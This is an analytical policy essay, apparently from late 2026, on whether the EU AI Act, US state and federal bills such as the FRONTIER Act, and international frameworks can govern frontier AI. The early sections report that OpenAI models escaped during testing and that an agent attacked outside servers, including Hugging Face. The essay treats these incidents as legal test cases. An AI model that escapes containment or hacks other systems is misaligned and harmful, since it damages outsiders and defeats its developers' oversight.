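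Four months is too short to judge the Commission's enforcement. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, the Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine two years later. At a similar pace, a fine under the AI Act would come in late 2028, when the models involved would be long out of date. An investigation can still change a company's behaviour before it ends, if the company expects to lose.

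The record on prevention is less encouraging. The duty to assess and reduce systemic risks had applied for almost a year when the models escaped, though nobody could yet enforce it. About a month after enforcement began, MLex reported another incident involving OpenAI's models, this time against a German website. These incidents show that a legal duty to manage risk doesn't guarantee that a company will manage it well. The law may still have an effect, because nobody knows how many other incidents it prevented.

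### Does the Act cover a model that escapes during testing?

The outcome may depend on the AI Act's exemption for research, testing and development of models before they go on the market or into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used only for research or prototyping before release. The exemption is sensible because developers need to run experiments to find out what a model can do, and requiring a full risk assessment before each one could delay the tests that reveal dangers.

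The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that attacks another company's servers affects the real world. But both companies apparently intended to keep their tests contained, so a court would have to decide whether a test counts as real-world testing if it reaches outside systems by accident.

The Commission could also argue that the companies were using the models internally, not just testing them. It considers a model to be on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to providing a service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. It told MLex that internal use like that in these incidents might qualify, and that it would assess each case separately.

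Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, examines this question for Apollo Research, which tests AI models. Under Pistillo's proposed reading, the Act would not cover research and testing before a company starts using a model internally. It would apply once staff start using the model, for example to write software, unless the company had developed and used it solely for scientific research. This interpretation would prevent a company from avoiding the law by using its best model only internally. But it might not help the Commission in the present cases if the models were still only being tested.

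Another argument relies on Article 55, which requires providers to address systemic risks from a model's development as well as its use. If a model is on the EU market or is later placed there, the provider's duties may also cover earlier testing. The release status of the escaped OpenAI models therefore matters, and reports appear to conflict. The Next Web identified one as Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time, while MLex described the models as unreleased.

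Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that a case-by-case approach was "not enough for legal certainty". He thinks lawmakers would need to update the Act if the exemption turned out to cover such incidents. He seems right, because a hack does outsiders the same damage whether or not the model was on sale, though there is a good case for exempting experiments that stay inside a laboratory. Ordinary laws on hacking and compensation may still apply, but they mainly deal with harm after it has happened. California's SB 53 avoids much of this problem by explicitly covering the risks from a developer's internal use of its models.

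### Staff and costs

Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the AI Office has more than 140 employees, over 40 of them in its safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). In July, The Next Web put the unit that evaluates the most advanced models at 36 people, about one for each company that received an information request. Some of those companies employ thousands.

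Members of the European Parliament from several political groups warned in May that the office's resources did not match its tasks. A think tank, Pour Demain, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. Most experts in the Delphi study had also considered enforcement resources important. The 2026 amendments call for "adequate" staff but leave funding to the normal budget process. They also give the office more systems to supervise, including AI built into very large online platforms.

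A regulator needs access to models as well as enough staff. Before August the Commission had trouble getting access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities. A Commission spokesperson said it would ensure access, if needed, once its powers began (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). A legal right to examine a model is useful only if the office has people who can recognise a misleading test result. To help with this, the Commission has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

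Estimates of what companies will pay vary widely, and most were made before the EU AI Act took its final form. A 2021 study for the European Commission, led by Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies, put the annual cost of meeting the main requirements at about €29,300 for a high-risk system that cost €170,000 to develop, or 17% of the development cost. This estimate assumes that the company was doing none of the required work already. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) attributes to the Commission a range of €23,850 to €40,400 each for certain high-risk systems.

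The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank with ties to the technology industry, made a much higher estimate in 2021, that a small company with one high-risk system could pay up to €400,000. The difference comes largely from the cost of setting up a quality management system, a set of procedures for checking how the company designs and tests its products. A medical device manufacturer already has one, so it would pay much less than a start-up that has to create one. The 2026 amendments let all small and medium-sized companies use a simplified version, which should lower the highest estimates.

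These are all forecasts, because the high-risk requirements don't apply yet. They don't cover frontier developers' costs. They also don't measure benefits, such as discrimination avoided or greater willingness to buy AI, so they can't show whether the Act is worth its cost.

### Can the law keep up?

The claim that technology changes faster than legislators can respond is called the pacing problem. The AI Act is a good example. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, a year and a half before the release of ChatGPT. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began more than five years after the proposal, and the main high-risk rules will start more than six and a half years after it. A company could develop several generations of models in that time.

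The usual reply is that broad duties and delegated rules can adapt, as the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models are meant to. The Act requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks of any kind, so legislators did not need to foresee an agent hacking Hugging Face. Virkkunen said in April 2026 that the Act already covered AI agents, according to Bertuzzi (2026). The Commission must also adjust the 10²⁵ threshold when technical developments require it, and can designate a dangerous model below it.

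The drawbacks of this flexibility are that companies can't always tell in advance what a broad duty requires, and that the detailed rules can arrive late. The European Commission has called its own thinking about regulating AI agents "only preliminary", whereas Singapore published a governance framework for agents in January 2026. The high-risk rules were delayed because the Act relied on standards that other bodies had not finished. Delegation therefore works best when the body writing the detailed rules has a deadline and enough staff to meet it, and when a temporary rule can apply if the deadline is missed.

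Legislation isn't always slow. China published draft measures on generative AI in April 2023 and brought the final version into force that August. Its agencies could move quickly partly because they didn't need the agreement of an elected parliament and 27 governments, which also meant fewer people could object. The EU also acted fairly quickly on sexual deepfakes. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X over images made with its Grok tool, and by July lawmakers had added a new ban to the AI Act. They agreed on the harm and already had a suitable bill under negotiation.

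Guidance can be quicker to revise than law, but companies are free to ignore the new version. Slow lawmaking is also a problem for governments that wait. A government that relies on guidance until a serious accident may then need years to pass a law, or may pass a bad one in a hurry.

### Do EU rules spread abroad?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's ability to set standards for the rest of the world. Other governments may copy EU rules, or companies may follow them everywhere because making a separate European product costs more. Bradford argues that whether companies do this depends on several conditions, including a large market that they don't want to leave and products that are hard to adapt to each country.

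Frontier AI only partly meets these conditions. A developer usually trains one model for the whole world, so a safety test it runs for the EU also benefits users elsewhere. Labels, reports to regulators and release dates are much easier to vary by country. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its models from the EU, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment, although its complaint was mainly about data protection.

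It is also hard to tell how much the EU's rules have changed what companies do, because the leading developers had safety frameworks before the EU's code required one. The Commission's information requests are stronger evidence of influence, since they went to companies in America and Asia that want to sell in Europe. But the EU has less leverage over a developer that keeps a model for internal use or offers it to only a few customers. The Commission's difficulties with Mythos and the dispute over the research exemption both illustrate this.

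Evidence that governments are copying the EU is mixed. South Korea's law has risk categories and transparency duties like the EU's. Brazil's Senate approved a risk-based bill in December 2024, and Vietnam passed a risk-based law a year later. But South Korea chose very small fines, and its computing threshold is ten times the EU's and the same as California's. Japan, the UK, India and Singapore had seen the EU's proposals and chose a different approach.

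The EU may have more influence through particular procedures than through the Act as a whole. An Illinois bill, for example, would accept adherence to the EU's safety requirements. Other governments are more likely to borrow such procedures if the AI Office shows that it can apply them competently. The delay to the high-risk rules gives those governments a reason to wait.

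## Who wants federal AI law in the United States, and who wants state law?

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, so the states have written their own, and the main dispute is over whether Congress should stop them. A valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws, and Congress can also bar states from legislating on a subject at all. Congress can use this power, called preemption, to replace weak state rules with strict national ones or to remove state rules without replacing them.

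In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed to stop states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years, with almost no federal duties in return. A five-year compromise also failed. That July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the proposal from a budget bill, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. By November Republicans were again circulating language to preempt state AI laws, according to Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025), but they dropped it from the annual defence bill. Since then the argument has been largely about what Congress would offer in exchange for the states' powers.

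### What the state laws require

| Law | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar, but with 72 hours to report incidents; file ownership details with the state | $3 million for a repeat violation | Starts in January 2027 |
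| Colorado's AI Act (2024) | Take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | $20,000 per violation | Replaced by SB 189 |

The California and New York laws are so alike that a developer could largely satisfy both by using one framework and meeting the shorter reporting deadline, which is 72 hours. Illinois's audit law has similar transparency duties and the same 72-hour deadline. Companies' frequent complaint about a "patchwork" of state laws is therefore fairly weak for frontier safety. It is stronger for hiring software and chatbots, where definitions and duties differ more between states.

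Colorado shows that a state can correct its own AI law, and give businesses much of what they want, without action by Congress. Its original law covered developers and users of AI that helps make important decisions, such as who gets a job or a loan. Businesses found the law burdensome, and the legislature delayed it and then replaced it with a version that *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes as less onerous and more business-friendly.

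*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. In 2024, for example, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely.

The laws that passed leave companies a lot of freedom. Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, notes that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a "barebones" framework, and that California has no realistic way to demand the detail xAI's competitors provide. This is a good argument for a stronger federal law, but not for removing SB 53 before one exists.

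### What a president can do without Congress

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Justice to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. California had the most to lose, because it had enacted more AI regulations than any other state since 2016, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

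An executive order directs federal agencies, but it can't repeal a state law. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal preemption move since that order, arguing that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). EPIC is right about a president acting alone, but an agency can override state law, though only if Congress has given it the authority. To block a state law, the Justice Department has to persuade a court that the law violates the Constitution or an existing federal statute.

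Two Supreme Court cases about pork show how federal preemption affects state laws. In 2012 the Court held that federal law preempted a California ban on selling certain meat, because Congress had expressly barred states from adding their own requirements for slaughterhouses. In 2023 it upheld another California ban, on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although most of the costs fell on farmers in other states. Congress had passed no law preempting that ban. State AI laws are closer to the second case, unless Congress passes a law preempting them.

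An order can still discourage states from legislating, since a state may not want to risk a lawsuit or lose money. The White House has also pressured Republican legislators. In February 2026 it opposed an AI transparency bill in Utah sponsored by Doug Fiefia, a Republican.

Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that in March the White House asked Congress to set a "minimally burdensome" national standard and to stop states from regulating AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon". States would keep general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children's safety. A model trained in one state can affect people in all the others, which supports having a national rule but doesn't show that the rule should be light.

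The administration has been stricter in practice than its stated preference suggests. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. Bullock writes that this effectively forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. No state had done anything comparable. The administration evidently accepts severe restrictions when it can choose them case by case, even though it resists strict statutory duties. This approach gives companies no advance notice and no clear way to appeal.

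### The House draft of June 2026

On 4 June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of a Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Bullock calls the draft a true compromise, "which means that everyone hates it". Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium, while Trahan had favoured more oversight.

The draft defines catastrophic risk much as SB 53 does, but does not require the harm to occur in a single incident. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), developers with annual revenue above $500 million would have to publish a framework explaining how they identify such risks, protect model weights and manage internal use. They could be fined up to $1 million a day for violations.

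These developers would also have to hire a licensed private verifier within a year of the law's enactment, and every six months after that, to check whether they had complied and whether their safeguards were adequate. Illinois will require audits only once a year. The draft would raise the annual budget of the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which would license the verifiers, from $15 million to $100 million.

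In return, for three years states could not have or enforce any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. They would keep generally applicable laws and laws on what happens after a model is deployed. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says that the draft would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws and preempt California's rule on disclosing training data. But Roll Call points out that the draft does not distinguish between federalising a law and preempting it. A briefing by the law firm DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), concludes that the draft could preempt all three frontier laws.

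It is hard to say how many other laws courts would strike down. Suppose a state requires chatbot companies to prevent their products from encouraging children to harm themselves. The law's text governs the deployed product, but if a company can comply only by retraining its model, a court might decide that the law regulates development. Bullock expects courts to look at a law's practical effect, as the Supreme Court did in the 2012 pork case, and thinks they would strike down more than the three frontier laws.

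Bullock worries more about blocking laws that states have not written yet. A three-year bar would cover 2027 through 2029, when AI could become much more dangerous and voters might demand rules that were politically unrealistic in 2026. The expiry date limits this problem, but three years is a long time in AI. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework proposed so far but judged that it would do more harm than good as written.

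### How the draft became the FRONTIER Act

The sponsors revised the frontier safety provisions over seven weeks and introduced them as a separate bill on 23 July, according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, cited the escape of OpenAI's models, which had become public that week.

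The table compares the two texts, using a *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office. The 72-hour deadline comes from *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026).

| Feature | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| What states may not regulate | Development of AI models | Transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk from frontier AI |
| How long the bar lasts | Three years | No end date |
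| Outside checks | Licensed verifier every six months | Annual audit for large developers; continuous assessment by a licensed verifier for the very largest |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Emergency power to halt a model | None | Up to 90 days, renewable |

The emergency power, a major addition, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could demand a hearing and go to court. Breaking an order could bring penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. No other federal official could restrict a model on those grounds. This would give the government more power than any state law does, and companies more protection than Anthropic had in June.

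Many of the bill's duties would apply to very few companies. A "large" developer must have revenue above $50 million and have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. A developer that cheaply trained a model above the computing threshold might therefore have to report incidents but not write a framework. Officials could raise the thresholds by rule, according to the summary, which does not mention lowering them. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, federal officials might have to wait for Congress to extend the law.

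The standard for judging a company's safeguards is also debatable. The verifier would assess whether the safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a company expects $50 billion in benefits from a model and estimates a 1% chance that it will cause $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model would pass, although most people would probably reject that gamble. The result also depends on a probability that nobody knows how to measure well.

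The House has not passed the bill. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Unless the current Congress passes the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Which companies want preemption?

OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state laws in March 2025. OpenAI and other companies and investors argue that one national rulebook would cost less to follow than fifty state ones and would help the United States stay ahead of China. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade association, opposed SB 53.

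Anthropic has also said that it would prefer a federal standard, but it endorsed SB 53 in September 2025 on the grounds that AI would keep advancing before Washington agreed on one. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had opposed the ten-year moratorium as too blunt. The companies therefore disagree mainly about whether to support state laws until federal rules arrive, or to oppose them and accept having no rules in the meantime.

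The case for uniformity is strongest for smaller companies, which can less easily afford lawyers in many states. But the state frontier laws apply mainly to large developers and are already very similar, so those developers would save relatively little if Congress replaced them with an identical federal law. They would gain more from a guarantee that states couldn't adopt stricter rules later.

### Objections to preemption and objections to weak duties

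State officials from both parties objected to the 2025 moratorium. Forty attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and about 260 legislators from all 50 states signed letters against it. Many conservatives who like light regulation also want states to protect children, and dislike being overruled by Washington. Attorneys general have a more practical interest, because they enforce state laws. The FRONTIER Act would let them enforce the federal rules and receive companies' reports, but a state that wanted stricter rules on the same subjects would have to persuade Congress.

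Unions and consumer advocates were among the first to criticise the June draft (Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026)). The draft preserved general labour law and would have required 60 days' notice of mass layoffs in which AI was a substantial factor. But unions have been asking state legislatures for more protections, such as limits on automated management, and some of these could affect how a company designs a model.

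Several groups oppose preemption even when it comes with federal duties. Brad Carson, head of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI safeguards, said the draft turned a floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project used nearly the same words and said the draft traded away protections "for nothing in return", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The draft included audits and fines, so "nothing" is an exaggeration, but it offered little to people worried about chatbots or discrimination.

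Other critics objected mainly that the draft offered too little federal regulation in exchange for preempting state law. The House Democrats' AI commission rejected it within hours, saying it did not "meet the enormity of the moment". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its attention to loss of control, but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Stronger federal duties could in principle win over critics like these, but not people who think states should always be free to go further.

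Changes to the bill won some of them over. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, opposed the June draft because it would have preempted too much state law. After the sponsors narrowed the preemption, the group called the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)", according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *ICYMI*. Bullock also opposed the draft, but called the new bill by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced anywhere. Both had said in advance what would change their minds, which makes it more likely that the breadth of preemption was their real objection.

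Trahan's office collected more endorsements in *What They're Saying*, which omits the bill's opponents. These supporters liked the bill for different reasons, and they had reservations. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praised it as "light-touch". Encode, one of the groups behind SB 53, called it a step in the right direction but said that important issues remained. The supporters could easily disagree again over whether officials should use the bill's powers cautiously or aggressively.

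Timing is now one of the main criticisms. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* warns that the bill would bar state laws immediately, while a market of qualified verifiers would take years to develop. AVERI, an AI auditing institute, also wants state laws to remain until their federal replacements are ready. This seems easy to fix, since Congress could delay preemption until the first federal audits begin. ARI also objects that the bill has no expiry date or channel for whistleblowers.

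### What the campaign money shows

Leading the Future, a network of political committees that favours a national AI standard, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first major target was Alex Bores, the Democratic legislator who wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in New York. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* (2025), citing CNBC, reports that the network planned to spend many millions on advertisements against Bores.

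Meta put $20 million into a committee for state elections in California. On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards and opposes preemption unless Congress adopts stronger protections. Shortly before the June draft, ARI bought advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

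These sums are stronger evidence of what the donors want than their public statements are. Anthropic's donation is consistent with its support for SB 53. Meta's spending suggests that it expects states to keep making AI law whatever Congress does. Leading the Future singled out Bores even though his law closely resembles California's, which suggests that its backers want more than consistent rules.

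The network may have chosen to oppose Bores because of an earlier version of his bill, however. It announced its campaign against him before the governor signed the RAISE Act, when the bill was considerably stricter and would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Brockman donated personally, so his donation doesn't establish what OpenAI wanted as a company. The $100 million and the two sums of $20 million are initial commitments, not totals for the election. A wealthy donor can also outspend thousands of people who care just as much.

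### After the midterms

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections and take over in January. Smith and colleagues (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state AI laws to survive but think the results could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Technology shares lost about $2.5 trillion in the days after the vote. Investors may have expected stricter rules, but they also had reason to worry about limits on data centres.

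Republicans can no longer pass broad preemption on their own. Democrats will choose which bills reach a vote and can call company executives and officials to testify. They still can't easily enact a strict law, because most Senate bills need 60 of 100 votes and overriding a veto by President Trump would take two-thirds of each chamber.

Any federal law in the next two years will therefore probably have to combine duties strong enough for Democrats with some of the preemption Trump wants. The FRONTIER Act is the obvious starting point, and its Democratic sponsors will be in the majority. But they will have to persuade colleagues who rejected the June draft, including progressives in Massachusetts. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reported that these progressives criticised Trahan for writing it. Democrats who think they will win the presidency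 in 2028 may also prefer to wait for a law without preemption. Meanwhile, New York's law takes effect in January, and other states can still copy it or go further.

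## Who backs international frameworks, and can they work?

Neither the United States nor China can pass a law that stops a developer in the other country from building a dangerous model. Partly for this reason, almost every government has endorsed at least one international framework on AI. But the frameworks with the most members require little of them, and the United States, home to most frontier developers, opposes giving any international body authority over AI.

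### What the existing frameworks require

| Framework | Who has joined | Who is missing | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles (2019) | Nearly 50 governments | China, India, Russia | Nothing enforceable |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics (2021) | 193 states | The United States, then outside UNESCO | Periodic progress reports |
| New Delhi summit declaration (2026) | 86 states and two international organisations | None of the leading AI powers | Nothing enforceable |
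| G7 Hiroshima reporting scheme (2025) | 20 organisations in the first round | Chinese developers | Published answers to a questionnaire |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Signatories include the EU, UK, US and Japan | China, India | Binding duties for states that ratify |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue (2025) | Open to all UN members | The US voted against appointing the panel | Annual reports and meetings |

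Under the OECD's principles, governments and developers should make AI transparent, safe and accountable. A 2024 revision added that people should be able to override or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. Governments face no penalty for ignoring the principles, but the principles have influenced binding law. The EU AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention define an AI system in much the same words as the OECD. China, India and Russia endorsed a version of the principles through the G20 in 2019.

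The recommendation from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, is more specific. For example, it opposes using AI for mass surveillance or "social scoring" (rating people on their behaviour). China endorsed it and still runs one of the world's largest surveillance systems, so an endorsement is poor evidence of what a government will do. The United States rejoined UNESCO in 2023 but is due to leave again at the end of December 2026.

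At the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU endorsed a declaration acknowledging that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. About 60 countries signed a broader statement at the Paris summit in February 2025, but the United States and Britain refused. The United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later. That declaration relies on voluntary initiatives and contains much less about catastrophic harm than the Bletchley one.

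The G7 group of rich democracies wrote a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023 through its Hiroshima Process. Companies that join the related reporting scheme answer questions about how they identify risks and secure their models, and the OECD publishes the answers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft reported in the first round. Nobody audits the answers, and a company can meet the scheme's requirements by honestly describing a weak safeguard. The reports are useful mainly because they let outsiders compare companies' answers to the same questions.

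The Council of Europe's convention is the only treaty among these frameworks. A state that ratifies it must ensure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must give people a way to complain about serious violations. Each state can either apply the same duties to private companies or deal with them by other means. The treaty does not cover national defence or require testing models for dangerous capabilities, and it lets states exempt activities that protect national security. To take effect, it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council members, and it had not reached that number by the end of 2025. The Biden administration signed it, but the Trump administration has shown no interest in ratifying it.

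In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI governance, neither of which can make rules. The panel's 40 experts serve as individuals and publish a yearly summary of the evidence on AI's risks and benefits. Its mandate excludes military AI, and it can't recommend particular policies. The Global Dialogue brings together governments, companies and campaigners, and its first two meetings are planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Ten members, including the United States, Britain and the EU, founded a separate network of government testing institutes in 2024. The network, which does not include China, runs joint tests.

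### Who asks for more

Governments without frontier developers have reason to want an international framework, since they can't inspect the models their citizens use and have little leverage over companies abroad. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a UN advisory body examined seven recent AI initiatives outside the UN. It found that seven states had taken part in all of them, while 118, mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America, had taken part in none. Many governments without frontier developers prefer the UN because each has a vote there, but the mostly European experts in the Delphi study rated it last among the possible forums.

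Not all of these governments want an international safety regulator. More than 140 states sponsored a Chinese-led General Assembly resolution in 2024 that called for help with skills, computing power and access to AI. A government can support a "global framework" mainly in the hope of such help, and that framework might do nothing about catastrophic risk.

China has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation with headquarters in Shanghai, and would gain influence from it. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes China as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. But the United States had similar reasons to sponsor the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI in March 2024, before US policy changed.

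Campaigners and researchers are more likely to ask for prohibitions. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of government, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, urging governments to agree by the end of 2026 on AI uses and behaviours to ban, and to enforce the agreement. Some employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed as individuals, but the companies did not. The organisers' examples include letting AI launch nuclear weapons and building systems that copy themselves without human permission. They argue that these dangers cross borders and that companies' own promises aren't enough. Governments had not reached such an agreement by early December 2026.

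OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) says the world will probably need an international AI agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. The agency could inspect the most powerful AI projects, require audits and restrict how companies release models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, repeated the comparison at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, nine months after telling the Senate that requiring government approval for releases would be disastrous.

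These positions are compatible if OpenAI objects mainly to rules that its foreign competitors can avoid, since an international agency could also restrain Chinese developers. But a company can also more easily support an agency that may never exist than a licensing requirement that Congress could enact. In 2026, several frontier developers expressed conditional support for a pause, which may likewise have been easy to offer because the pause might never happen.

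### Why the United States and others object

The Trump administration's objections are partly about sovereignty. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". The administration's AI Action Plan (2025) adds that Chinese companies have tried to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the scientific panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

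A country has good reason to be careful about giving foreign inspectors power over its companies, but that objection is much weaker against a panel that can only publish reports. The administration may fear that the reports will create pressure for stricter rules later, as reports on climate change have.

Trump is also worried about losing the American lead. Before meeting Xi Jinping in September 2026, he said of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Whether an agreement would threaten that lead depends on its terms. If both countries delayed every new model by three months for testing, the United States would stay ahead by the same amount of time. A permanent cap on capability would threaten the lead more, because China could catch up once American models reached the limit.

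Critics are right that treaties are slow. The Council of Europe began preparatory work in 2019 and adopted its AI convention in 2024, and the technology changed enormously in between. Governments can move faster if they are willing to proceed without some countries. They negotiated the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines in about 14 months, but the United States, Russia and China did not join. An AI treaty without the United States and China would cover few frontier developers.

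A government may refuse to sign an international statement for reasons other than wanting less regulation. Britain said it refused to sign the Paris statement because the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal sufficiently with national security. The United States, which also didn't sign, complained about excessive regulation at the same summit. Counting both simply as opponents of international frameworks would hide this difference.

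### Can states check that others comply?

Supporters of an international AI agency mention nuclear safeguards more often than any other precedent. A state without nuclear weapons declares its nuclear material to the IAEA. Inspectors then measure the material, put seals on containers, install cameras and look for discrepancies. They try to detect a loss of about the amount needed for one bomb, such as 8 kg of plutonium, before the state could turn it into a weapon.

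An AI agreement could count advanced chips in a similar way. Yonadav Shavit, in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), proposes a system with three parts:

1. Chips occasionally save a copy of part of the model that they are training.
2. The developer keeps a record of each large training run.
3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips and check that the saved copies match the record.

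Inspectors would not need to examine every chip. Suppose a country has declared 100,000 chips and secretly uses 2% of them for a forbidden training run. If inspectors pick 150 at random, and a check always reveals misuse, the probability that they find at least one of the offending chips is:

1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 95%

But this calculation covers only the chips inspectors know about. The IAEA had the same problem in Iraq, which hid a weapons programme at undeclared sites until after the 1991 Gulf War. States then drew up an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access, though each country can choose whether to accept it. Very large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity, but smuggled chips spread over many smaller sites would be much harder to find.

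The comparison with nuclear material also fails because someone can copy a finished model onto a portable drive, which is impossible with uranium. A company can also use the same chips to serve customers one day and train a forbidden model the next. Developers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the requirement had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a treaty that covered training runs above 10²⁶ operations would have to lower its threshold to about 1.25 × 10²⁵ after two years to cover the same capabilities.

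A political difference may matter more. The IAEA's full safeguards apply to states that have promised not to have nuclear weapons, and the five recognised nuclear powers accept inspections only at sites they choose to offer. An AI agreement would have to inspect the United States and China, whose position in AI resembles that of the nuclear powers. Both would worry that inspectors might steal valuable methods or learn about military projects.

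How well states can verify compliance depends on the rule. They could probably check a limit on very large training runs if both sides allowed inspections, but it would be much harder to check that no laboratory had built a system capable of copying itself. Many of the other behaviours on red-lines lists would be similarly hard to check.

### Do countries gain by staying out?

A country outside an agreement can attract developers who want to avoid the members' rules, and it still benefits if their caution prevents a disaster. Governments, like the two companies in the earlier example, also have an incentive to break a promise when others might break theirs.

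In civil aviation, countries have reduced this incentive by making foreign airlines' access conditional on safety. Under the 1944 Chicago Convention, states recognise each other's safety certificates if the certificates meet common minimum standards. A UN agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization, sets the standards and audits governments, but it can't ground an airline. Individual countries impose the penalties. When the United States found in May 2021 that Mexico's aviation authority fell short of the standards, it barred Mexican airlines from adding new US routes until September 2023.

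*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international body that would certify whether each country regulates AI adequately. Members would refuse to import products that depend on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export chips to those countries. The body would inspect governments and leave the governments to inspect companies, which might make it more acceptable to states that worry about sovereignty.

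Such a scheme works only if the members' markets are large enough. Suppose a country's developers can earn 20% more from other customers by skipping the rules, but lose all their sales in member states. Staying out leaves them with 84% of their previous revenue (0.7 × 1.2) if members provided 30% of it, but 108% if members provided only 10%. In this example, staying out pays whenever members account for less than about 17% of revenue. A small group of cautious countries would have trouble enforcing the rules, but each large economy that joined would make it more expensive for the others to refuse.

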